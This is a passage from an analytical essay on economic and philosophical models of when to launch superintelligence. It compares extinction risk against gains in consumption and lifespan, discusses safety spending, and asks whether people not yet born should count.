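which is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption afterwards. The size of the population and the discount rate scale this expression up or down without changing the best T.

Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g the growth in consumption from another year of AI, and δ the risk of death from that year. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as v is below g/δ. If v is 6, a 1% risk of death is as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. Another year of AI adds 10%, so they should run it. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should never switch it on.

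As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money means less to them. At a 1% yearly risk they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or ū + ln c if θ = 1,

and sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. He writes the curvature as γ in this paper, but it concerns consumption and is separate from risk aversion over lifespan.

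| Curvature of utility (θ) | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

Rich and poor people would also choose differently, even though the same decision would affect the survival of both. At θ = 2, the formula gives v = 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person would run the AI for more than five years, while the average American would refuse to run it at all.

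### Why years of life outweigh riches

In Jones's second model, AI can reduce deaths as well as raise consumption. People either adopt the AI permanently or never adopt it, and adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately (a "singularity"), and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

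| Curvature (θ) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

His model can include people born later, but with a birth rate of zero it covers only people alive at the start. In that case, the results above apply to living people who discount the future at 1% a year.

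At θ = 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk far more than infinite wealth does, because utility has a ceiling. With today's consumption set to 1 and θ = 2, a year at consumption c has utility 7 − 1/c, which is 6 now and always stays below 7. Even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better, or a twelfth better at θ = 3. In Bostrom's terms, wealth alone could raise the quality of life after launch to at most 1.17 times its present level, so his weights of 2 and 10 would need some other source, such as better health.

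Extra years don't lose value in this way. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, since one adds years of life and the other takes them away. Halving the death rate raises the value of a person's remaining life from 50 to 66.7 discounted years, which would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became richer. This is the same calculation as Bostrom's break-even risk, with a much smaller gain in lifespan.

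The ceiling exists only if θ is above 1, and evidence on how people value their own safety suggests that it is lower. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides on a later paper by Jones, Lashkari (2025) cites studies in which a 10% rise in income goes with a rise of about 5% to 10% in the value of a statistical life. He calculates that this corresponds to a θ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. At θ = 2, the same rise in income would increase the value of a year of life by about 23%.

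If θ is below 1, an AI that brought infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. The studies also can't show what people would want at 55 times today's consumption. But they weaken the case for caution when AI brings only wealth, because that case depends on the choice of θ. Longer lives have a large effect whatever the value of θ.

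### Adding safety progress

Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI while its risk can still be reduced, but he leaves this out of his calculations. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of delay to the running-time model, along with growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, this ordinary growth alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, because people who switch the AI off no longer give up all future growth.

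Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The effect on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. For longer pauses, during which the risk falls by 10% or 20% a year, the original results favoured a pause in only a few cases. An August 2025 correction says the original code missed some of the best solutions, and that pausing is best under the new code in cases where it wasn't under the old one.

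These pauses can remove little danger, since the AI starts with a yearly risk of only 1% and people can switch it off. Bostrom instead models the launch as a single, irreversible gamble. The next table combines his falling launch risk with Jones's utility function to show how much the best launch date depends on what AI brings. It assumes a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, θ = 2, a 1% discount rate and Jones's figures for growth and deaths without AI.

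| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 41 years | 0.7% |
| 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 years | 29% | 22 years | 4.8% |
| 10% growth and a life expectancy of 1,400 years | 50% | 17 years | 8.1% |

Living people therefore have little reason to hurry towards a superintelligence that would only make them rich. They would do best to wait 41 years, although a third of them would die in that time. Even with lives of 1,400 years, the best wait is much longer than Bostrom's 9.4 years, mainly because Jones's death rate of 1%, which is closer to the real one, makes waiting less dangerous than Bostrom's 2.5%.

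### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. Each person weighs consumption now against a better chance of surviving the danger. His main case gives future generations no weight.

He assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would halve the rest. A statistical life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and θ is 2. With these figures, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly because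 the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life it is based on. GDP per person is about $85,000, so each person would give up roughly $134,000 over the decade. In return, their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The mismatch appears to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The formula uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

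If both cover ten years, the best budget in Jones's main case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, the corrected formula again gives 15.8% of GDP. Heavy spending still makes sense for someone who agrees with Geoffrey Hinton that a 10% risk within a decade is not unreasonable. At a 1% risk, it makes sense only if safety work is cheaper than Jones assumes.

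Jones supports his result by comparing it with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. The 4% was also a single loss, whereas his main case calls for almost four times as much every year for ten years.

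Lashkari adds that people could see who was dying of Covid and what the restrictions cost, while both the danger from AI and the means of reducing it are more speculative. He also compares AI risk to climate change, which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP to mitigate and prevent.

### When the safety work is cheap

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion for a much smaller budget. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would take 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

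Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people worldwide, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves more than 180,000 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, which leaves $517 billion, still more than the package's cost.

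The calculation uses cautious values for a life and for the discount rate, but the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by arguing that, across 1,000 worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. For the benefits to living Americans to cover the cost, the package would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.077 points.

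Most of the package's money goes to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, so the result is not mainly about AI. But by the same arithmetic, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by 0.002 percentage points, or about 1 in 50,000.

The two budgets differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much risk the money would remove. In Jones's main case, spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, removes 0.25 percentage points of risk. At that rate, removing 0.1 points would cost about $11 trillion, 28 times as much as Shulman and Thornley assume. Neither figure comes from a measurement of how much safety spending has reduced the danger from AI.

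### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

| Model | What people choose | What they take as given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's waiting model | A launch date | How fast AI becomes safer | Wait 9.4 years if risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year |
| Jones on growth | How long to run the AI | A yearly risk of 1% | 4.5 years at θ = 2 |
| Jones on spending | A yearly budget | That AI will arrive, and when | 15.8% of GDP, or nothing if costs cover all ten years |
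| Shulman and Thornley | Whether to fund a fixed package | How much danger it removes | Fund it |

A person can, without contradiction, accept a large risk from AI and want to spend heavily on reducing it. In Bostrom's waiting model, it is best to launch at a risk of 18.6%, but at that risk people live an average of 260 fewer years than they would with a safe launch. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would give each of them 14 more years on average, a third of what they could expect without superintelligence. The longer people would live if the launch succeeded, the more risk they should accept if they can't reduce it, and the more they should spend on reducing it if they can.

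Adding up each person's risk in this way ignores whether others would outlive them, which people may care about. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, but Jones concedes that many people would regard extinction as worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025) offer an evolutionary explanation in *The Economics of p(doom)*. People can accept more risk to their own lives than to humanity because their children may survive them, whereas extinction would kill their children too. Living people who want their children to outlive them therefore have a reason to accept less risk than these models recommend, even if the interests of unborn people don't count.

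Lashkari also doubts that people can choose the pace of AI and the safety budget separately, because most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how companies develop AI. A government that required a year of testing before each launch, for example, would both delay AI and increase the safety budget.

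## Who counts as a person alive today

Bostrom's models include only the eight billion people alive now, however long the launch of superintelligence is delayed. Philosophers who hold person-affecting views disagree about whether that is the right group. The disagreement hardly matters for a one-year delay, during which about 130 million people would be born, less than 2% of the current population. It matters more for a 20-year delay, during which about 2.6 billion would be born.

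### Making people happy

The modern debate began with an objection to utilitarianism. Critics said that anyone who wants as much happiness as possible ought to have as many happy children as possible. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson replied that utilitarian duties are owed to particular people, so it must always be possible to say whose happiness an act would increase.

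Narveson imagines a country, Fervia, whose king promises that the Fervians will soon be much happier, because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. Average happiness will rise, but no present Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks that counting a happy birth as a gain involves the same trick. Side effects aside, nobody already alive becomes happier, and the child isn't happier than before, because the child didn't exist.

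In Narveson's view, parents who have a child they know will suffer break a duty to prevent suffering, and a real person suffers as a result. But a couple who decide against having a happy child leave nobody with a complaint. Philosophers call this pair of claims the procreation asymmetry. In 1973 Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He compares the asymmetry to promising, since people should keep their promises but have no duty to make as many as possible.

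In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Derek Parfit replied to Narveson by contrasting an impersonal principle, that we ought to increase happiness, with a person-affecting one, that it is better to affect people for the better. His best-known challenge to the person-affecting principle is the non-identity problem, set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a woman can have a child now who will have a poor life, or wait and have a different child who will have a good one. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child can't complain as long as its life is worth living, because it would otherwise never have existed.

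The choice of a launch date raises the same problem. Superintelligence would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so a different date would soon lead to different children being born. Suppose a hurried launch left everyone born in 2060 with a life barely worth living, while a slower one would have led to different people being born that year, with good lives. The people born in 2060 after the hurried launch would be no worse off because of it, since they would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, their poor lives would give no reason to have waited.

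### Three ways of counting

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* distinguishes several views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning that the person's welfare doesn't matter in the usual way. Presentism gives full weight only to people who exist now, actualism to everyone who exists or ever will exist, and necessitarianism only to people who will exist whatever we choose.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three differ. Ann is alive today, Ben will be born next year under every plan, and Cara will be born only under plan 2 or plan 3. The table shows how many years of good life each would have.

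| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 50 | 20 | Never born |
| Plan 2 | 45 | 40 | 10 |
| Plan 3 | 40 | 35 | 60 |

A presentist considers only Ann and chooses plan 1. A necessitarian adds up the years for Ann and Ben, which come to 70, 85 and 75 under the three plans, and chooses plan 2. An actualist counts everyone who will in fact exist, which depends on the plan chosen. If people choose plan 1, Cara never exists, and plan 2 would have been better for Ann and Ben. If they choose plan 2, Cara exists, and plan 3 would have given all three more years in total (135 instead of 95). Plan 3 is the only plan that an actualist would still think best after choosing it.

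Each view has an awkward result. A presentist has no reason to care whether Ben's life is wonderful or agonising. A necessitarian prefers plan 2 to plan 3, even though Cara exists in both and loses 50 years under plan 2. That preference depends on plan 1 being available. Without plan 1, the necessitarian would have to count Cara and would prefer plan 3. The actualist's difficulty is clearer in the case of a launch.

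### People born during the wait

Suppose launch risk is 18% today and falls by 10% a year. Today's risk is just below the 18.6% threshold in Bostrom's basic model, so launching today is best for people now alive. The next table applies his formula to a launch today and a launch in 20 years, assuming that people born between those dates have the same death rate as everyone else. It leaves out anyone born after the launch.

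| | Years of life for the 8 billion alive today | Years of life for the 2.6 billion born during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Launch today | 9.2 trillion | Never born |
| Launch in 20 years | 6.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |

A presentist and a necessitarian would both launch today. The presentist leaves out the 2.6 billion because they don't exist yet, and the necessitarian leaves them out because their existence depends on the choice. A failed launch today would prevent their births, and a successful one would lead to different children being born.

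For an actualist who adds up years of life, the right choice depends on which choice people make. If they launch today, the 2.6 billion never exist, so launching was right. If they wait, the 2.6 billion are real people and the total is 9.6 trillion years, so waiting was right. Actualism therefore can't help people choose, because it approves of whichever option they take.

Who counts also depends on which launch dates are being considered. If the choice is between launching in 10 years and launching in 20, and it changes nothing before the earlier date, the 1.3 billion people born in the first decade will exist either way, so a necessitarian must count them in full. If launching today is also an option, a necessitarian no longer counts them, because their existence then depends on the choice.

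Views also differ on whether the good lives of extra people can excuse a harm to others. Thornley calls a view "hard" if they can't and "soft" if they sometimes can. In the table, people alive today lose 2.4 trillion years if we wait, so waiting is wrong on a hard view. On a soft view, waiting might be permissible for the sake of the 2.6 billion extra people, but it would never be required.

It would still be wrong to ignore these people once they are born. By the time of the launch, they will be living people on any of these views and will make up more than a quarter of everyone at risk.

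### When the chosen date arrives

In Bostrom's basic model, also counting people born between now and launch doesn't change the best launch date. The model gives everyone the same death rate regardless of age, so waiting stops being worthwhile at the same level of risk for a newborn as for a 90-year-old. This no longer holds if death rates rise with age, because people alive today grow old while those born later are still young.

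Suppose launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the time of the launch, people alive today die at a rate of 1% a year, while the rate for everyone then alive, including people born since, is 0.8%. By Bostrom's formula, the threshold is 8% for people alive today and 6.4% for everyone. Today's population should therefore plan to launch in about 17 years, but the people alive at that date should wait another two.

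The revisions are larger if the people in charge always come from the same age group, a possibility Bostrom raises in a footnote on how a pause could become permanent. If those with influence are never very old or very sick, they may want to wait for decades, and by then a new cohort with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them.

He gives no figures, but the same formula can be used to calculate some. Suppose the people in charge are always 40 years old and consider only their own age group. Their chance of dying within the year is 0.2%, and it doubles every eight years as they age. If the launch risk starts at 50%, the first group should plan to launch in 18 years. By then a new group of 40-year-olds is in charge, and they should wait another eight years. The next group should wait four more, and the one after that two more. The launch date settles at about 35 years from now, when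 the risk has fallen to 1.2% and a 40-year-old gains nothing by waiting longer. So replacing the people in charge roughly doubles the delay in this example but doesn't make it endless. The delay would be endless if the people in charge were always about 20 and expected life after launch to be no better than now, because their death rate is already as low as it would be after a successful launch.

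This differs from ordinary procrastination. In Bostrom's example, a swimmer who balks at cold water abandons their own plan and may later be glad if someone holds them to it. The successive groups of 40-year-olds never abandon a plan they made themselves. A binding agreement could help a society that keeps backing out of its own plan, but it would force these younger groups to launch on a date that suited their elders.

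People who foresee these revisions may launch too early. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) shows how with a two-step choice. Alice's welfare is 3 if she is the only person. If Bob is created too, a second choice gives either 2 to Alice and 5 to Bob, or 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Bob's interests count once he exists, so the second choice will favour him. Someone who considers only Alice at the first step foresees that she would get 2, and so decides not to create Bob. Alice then gets 3, though she could have had 4.

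If Alice stands for everyone alive today and Bob for the people born during a delay, the first choice is between launching now and waiting. The present generation might do best by waiting and then launching on a date that suits it, but it expects its successors to choose a date that suits the newcomers, so it launches now. Gustafsson criticizes actualism, but a presentist would make the same mistake.

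### Objections and replies

The non-identity problem divides person-affecting views into two kinds. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes a choice between creating Amy, with a welfare of 1, and creating Bobby, with a welfare of 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views treat Amy and Bobby as if they were the same person for this purpose and so require creating Bobby. On a wide view, the welfare of people born in 2060 after a hurried launch could count against that launch, even though a slower one would have produced different people.

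Thornley argues that both kinds fail. Against narrow views, he adds the option of creating both people, each with a welfare of 10. If creating Amy at 1 is still permissible, then it is permissible to choose an outcome that is worse for her than another in which everyone has a good life. If creating both is permissible, then it is permissible to lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create someone else with a mediocre life. If only creating Bobby is permissible, then adding the new option makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though choosing that option would itself be wrong.

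A defender can accept the last result because giving Amy 1 harms her only when she could have had 10. This explains why the extra option matters. But Thornley answers that the harm then counts against creating Amy at all, even though her life would be good and she would be glad to have it.

Wide views have trouble with choices made one at a time. Suppose a parent creates Amy and years later decides not to create Bobby. Each decision seems permissible alone, but together they produce the outcome that wide views forbid when the parent must choose between the two children. A wide view can forbid the sequence only if having had one child with a poor life can oblige a parent to have another child later. One reply is that people should sometimes judge an act as part of a longer plan. Thornley thinks this is implausible here, because Amy already exists and the earlier decision makes no difference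 to Bobby.

He concludes that people are required to create happy lives, other things being equal. Many would find that harder to accept than any of his puzzles. Impersonal views have unwelcome results too. Total utilitarianism could require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living in return for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long and happy future for humanity. Public policy also tends to leave out possible people. The Economist quotes the philosopher John Broome, who says that the lives of a person's potential children have "never been counted as part of the value of saving your life".

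Defenders have also tried to explain the asymmetry. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends it at length. In a conference talk, Nakamura (2026) derived it from a requirement that choices be consistent over time. On this account, creating a miserable life conflicts with how things look once the person exists, while declining to create a happy one is permissible.

These arguments don't settle which view is right, but they count against using a list of people alive today to judge a launch decades away. Few philosophers defend pure presentism, and a government that launched superintelligence in 2046 for the benefit of people born before 2027 would be ignoring everyone under 20.

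### Self-interest, voters and nations

Counting only living people differs from selfishness. A healthy 25-year-old who cared only about their own survival could wait decades at little risk. If they gave everyone alive equal weight, they would also have to consider the 62 million people who die each year. What is good for people can also differ from what they want. Bostrom mentions an old person who would prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and people who might want an earlier one for glory or profit.

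Elections don't represent everyone alive either. Children can't vote, although Bostrom's models count them in full. After a 20-year delay, about nine-tenths of the 2.6 billion people born during it would be under 18 and so have no vote on a launch that could kill them. But voters can support policies that benefit people not yet born, such as the safe storage of nuclear waste, which will remain dangerous for thousands of years.

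The national interest excludes most people alive today, but it usually includes a country's future citizens. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. A US government that cared only about them might launch superintelligence early to get ahead of a rival, even if waiting were better for the other 96%. But governments usually expect their country to outlast its present citizens, so extinction would defeat the national interest in a way that counting those citizens' lost years doesn't capture.

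### What extinction takes from the living

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes a case in which extinction does not shorten a person's life. The person lives to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. Scheffler expects that many people who knew this was coming would lose interest in long projects, such as the search for a cure for cancer, and perhaps in much else. If he is right, much of what living people value depends on others living after them.

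A launch that might kill everyone could harm living people in two ways besides shortening their lives. The prospect of extinction could make their work seem pointless beforehand, and extinction itself would end projects and traditions that they wanted others to continue. People disagree about whether events after a person's death can harm that person. Someone who thinks only experiences matter would count the first harm but not the second.

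The waiting model can include the unfinished projects by adding a loss of L years for each person alive today, including those who have died by then, if the launch kills everyone. This subtracts p(t)·L from the value of a launch at time t. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the results are as follows.

| Extra loss from extinction, per person | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait |
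|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 40 years | 94% | 9.6 years |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 17 years |

If people count humanity's extinction as an extra loss, as bad as losing an ordinary remaining lifetime, the best launch date is only about three months later, because they already stand to lose 1,400 years of life. The date would change much only if people cared about humanity's survival about as much as about their own chance of living for centuries. Some parents may care that much about their children's survival.

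Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes a narrower view of the harm in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She is a contractualist, so she judges an act by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind it. People who never exist can't reject anything, so she doesn't count the loss of future lives, or the end of civilisation in itself. She counts only the pain, early death and psychological distress of people who do exist. On this account, a launch that killed everyone would still be a terrible wrong, but extinction might wrong nobody if everyone freely decided to have no more children and was untroubled by the decision.

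Narveson went further and saw no moral point in the existence of a human race as such. Johann Frick accepts the asymmetry but disagrees about extinction. *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so people have reason to preserve it even though they have no duty to create happy lives. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, also rejects such a duty but accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction. If they are right, there is a reason for caution that Bostrom's formulas omit and that doesn't depend on how much living people would mind extinction.

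## How the date moves when future generations count

On an impersonal view, extinction is bad mainly because of the lives it would prevent. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, a region of space that includes our galaxy, could support. He put the number of stars in it at about 10¹³. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the region could support 10²³ people at once. At a century per life, each second of delay in settling it would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If the settlers were simulated minds instead, a computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so the region could run 10³⁸ minds, and about 10²⁹ lives would be lost for each second of delay.

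Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. If a civilisation that settles the region will last a billion years, and every year is equally valuable, arriving 10 million years late loses 1% of the total value. A rise of one percentage point in the chance of never arriving loses at least as much. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Existential risk here includes disasters that permanently cripple humanity as well as those that end it.

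That figure is the longest delay that a one-percentage-point cut in risk could justify, but nobody would need to wait that long for safer AI. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it drops below one in 100 million within about 160 years. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about a billionth and lose about a billionth of the future, so further delay would no longer be worthwhile, even if nothing else threatened humanity in the meantime. The loss from delay matters so little in these calculations that the phrase "astronomical waste" has changed its meaning. According to *Astronomical waste*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry, writers now usually use it to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, or does so badly, rather than the loss from expanding later.

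In the same article, Bostrom considered utilitarians who think their duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist. He thought this meant, in practice, people already alive, because almost any important choice changes who is born later. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He compared that loss to poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that preventing extinction was very important but not overriding.

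But he also thought it unreasonable to put the chance of such long lives below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years might be worth more than everything else in a person's life. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to want technology to develop quickly, and must weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, a tradeoff that the 2026 models quantify.

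### Binder's model

Binder's 2021 model does the same for the impersonal view. Its only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a successful launch. While people wait, there is a background extinction risk of σ a year from dangers such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. A successful launch ends the danger permanently, and a failed one ends humanity. The chance of success for a launch at time t is therefore the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

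S(t) = e^(−σt) · (1 − p(t)).

If launch risk falls at the rate r, waiting a little longer gains r·p in safety. It loses σ·(1 − p), the chance that humanity dies out during the wait when a launch would have succeeded. Waiting stops paying when the two are equal:

r·p = σ·(1 − p), which gives p* = σ/(σ + r).

Bostrom's threshold for living people, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), becomes m0/(m0 + r) if a successful launch makes them immortal. This is Binder's formula with the individual death rate in place of the extinction risk.

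The substitution makes a large difference because humanity can outlast everyone now alive. People die during the wait, but others are born, and the chance of eventual success stays the same. Binder's model gives those deaths no weight because it treats everything before the launch as negligible compared with what could come after.

The next table applies both formulas to a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

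| Whose future counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% (death) | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Humanity | 1% (extinction) | 8.7% | 7.9 years |
| Humanity | 0.1% (extinction) | 0.94% | 29 years |
| Humanity | 0.01% (extinction) | 0.09% | 51 years |

Real death rates over the next few decades are lower than the model's 2.5%, which lengthens the wait in the first row and narrows the gap.

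In Bostrom's model, with a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 29 years instead of eight months raises humanity's chance of a successful launch from 81% to 96%. But it lowers a living person's chance of seeing one from 80% to 48%, because about half of today's population would die during the wait.

### How large the background risk is

The estimates that McAleese takes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* give a rough idea of σ. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, add about one in 10,000. All these risks, together with natural pandemics, come to about 0.003% a year. In Binder's model, that would justify a wait of 62 years.

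Ord estimates that new technologies other than AI are much more dangerous, and puts the risk from engineered pandemics alone at one in 30 for the century. McAleese adds up the risks in this group and gets about 8%. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is slightly less than 0.1% a year, so the 29-year wait is closer to what Ord's figures imply. But if most of the danger came from one invention expected in 20 years, there would be a case for launching superintelligence before it, though that launch would be riskier than one nine years later.

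The two views differ even more if, as McAleese guesses, AI risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. In Bostrom's basic model, living people should then launch at once. In Binder's model, with σ at 0.1%, each year of waiting removes at least ten times as much risk as it adds, so humanity should wait 50 years, until the AI risk reaches zero.

Binder also applies the formula to governments. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may care about its own survival more than humanity's, and so use a higher σ. With σ at 1% a year, it would launch once the risk fell below 8.7%. Binder worries that publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is below 1%.

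But without the technique, with risk falling by 10% a year, the same government would have launched about three years later at a slightly higher risk. So publishing the technique does harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

### When both views recommend the same date

If waiting brings no safety, both views favour an immediate launch, but the acceptable risk is higher on the impersonal view. With r at zero, Binder's threshold is 100%, because a constant background risk will eventually kill everyone and any chance of escape is better than none. The limit for living people is 97.1%.

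Even slow progress separates them, as the next table shows for a starting risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 5% | None | 46 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

The two views differ on whether to wait at all if safety progress is between about 0.4% and 9% a year. They differ less when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small enough under either view. Someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem within a few years can therefore leave largely open the question of whether future generations should count. That question matters most to people who expect slow but steady progress.

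A high background risk also brings the dates closer together. If the background risk is 2.5% a year and the starting risk is 20%, launch should come after only five months on the impersonal view, and immediately for people alive today, who also face ordinary causes of death. But a background risk that high would give humanity only an 8% chance of surviving a century without superintelligence, whereas Ord's figures imply a chance above 90%.

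The risk σ also needn't be constant. Bostrom summarises a 2020 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If economic growth would end that period without superintelligence, σ would fall during the wait and a later launch would look better. There would be more reason to hurry if only superintelligence could end it.

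### When people are unsure which view is right

Someone might think the impersonal view is probably wrong but be unwilling to dismiss it. An obvious way to decide is to multiply the value each view gives an outcome by one's confidence in that view, then add the results. With Bostrom's figures, the interests of living people then have almost no influence on the choice of date. Eight billion people living another 1,400 years each would live about 11 trillion years in total. A population of 10²³ lasting a billion years would live 10³² years. Someone who gave the impersonal view a one-in-a-billion chance of being right would still count the future as about nine billion times more important, and would choose almost the same date as a convinced longtermist.

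This result depends on the future being very large and very safe. In a paper that Harris condenses in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. The case for reducing risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because humanity can then expect a longer future.

If the chance of extinction were 0.1% a year even after a successful launch, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. With a constant population of eight billion, that would mean eight trillion years of life to come. People alive today would have more than half of those years, at an average of about 580 each. Future generations would then not dominate the total unless the population became vastly larger.

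A moral parliament avoids the problem by limiting each view's influence. It is an imagined assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates bargain over what to do, and a view gets no extra votes for implying that more is at stake. The delegates for people alive today might, for example, accept a later launch in return for more spending on research into ageing.

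Another method is to put the views on a common scale before adding them. Each view gives 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best, and the scores count in proportion to one's confidence. If never launching is the worst option for both, the best date in the running example maximises

w · (E(t) − 40)/1,081 + (1 − w) · S(t)/0.962,

where w is the weight on people alive today and E(t) is their average remaining life. They get 40 years if nobody ever launches and 1,081 more at their best date, while humanity's best possible chance of success is 96.2%. The table again assumes a 20% starting risk, 10% progress and a background risk of 0.1%.

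| Weight on people alive today | Best wait | Launch risk by then | A living person's chance of seeing a successful launch | Humanity's chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 18.6% | 80% | 81% |
| 80% | 2.1 years | 16.0% | 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 5.6 years | 11.1% | 77% | 88% |
| 20% | 13.6 years | 4.8% | 68% | 94% |
| 0% | 29 years | 0.9% | 48% | 96% |

With equal weights, the best wait is 5.6 years. Compared with a wait of eight months, living people lose about three percentage points and humanity gains seven. Their interests conflict much less over the first few years than over the next two decades, because launch risk falls fastest in absolute terms at the start. A simple bargaining model, in which the delegates have equal power and nobody launches unless they agree, gives almost the same wait, 5.8 years.

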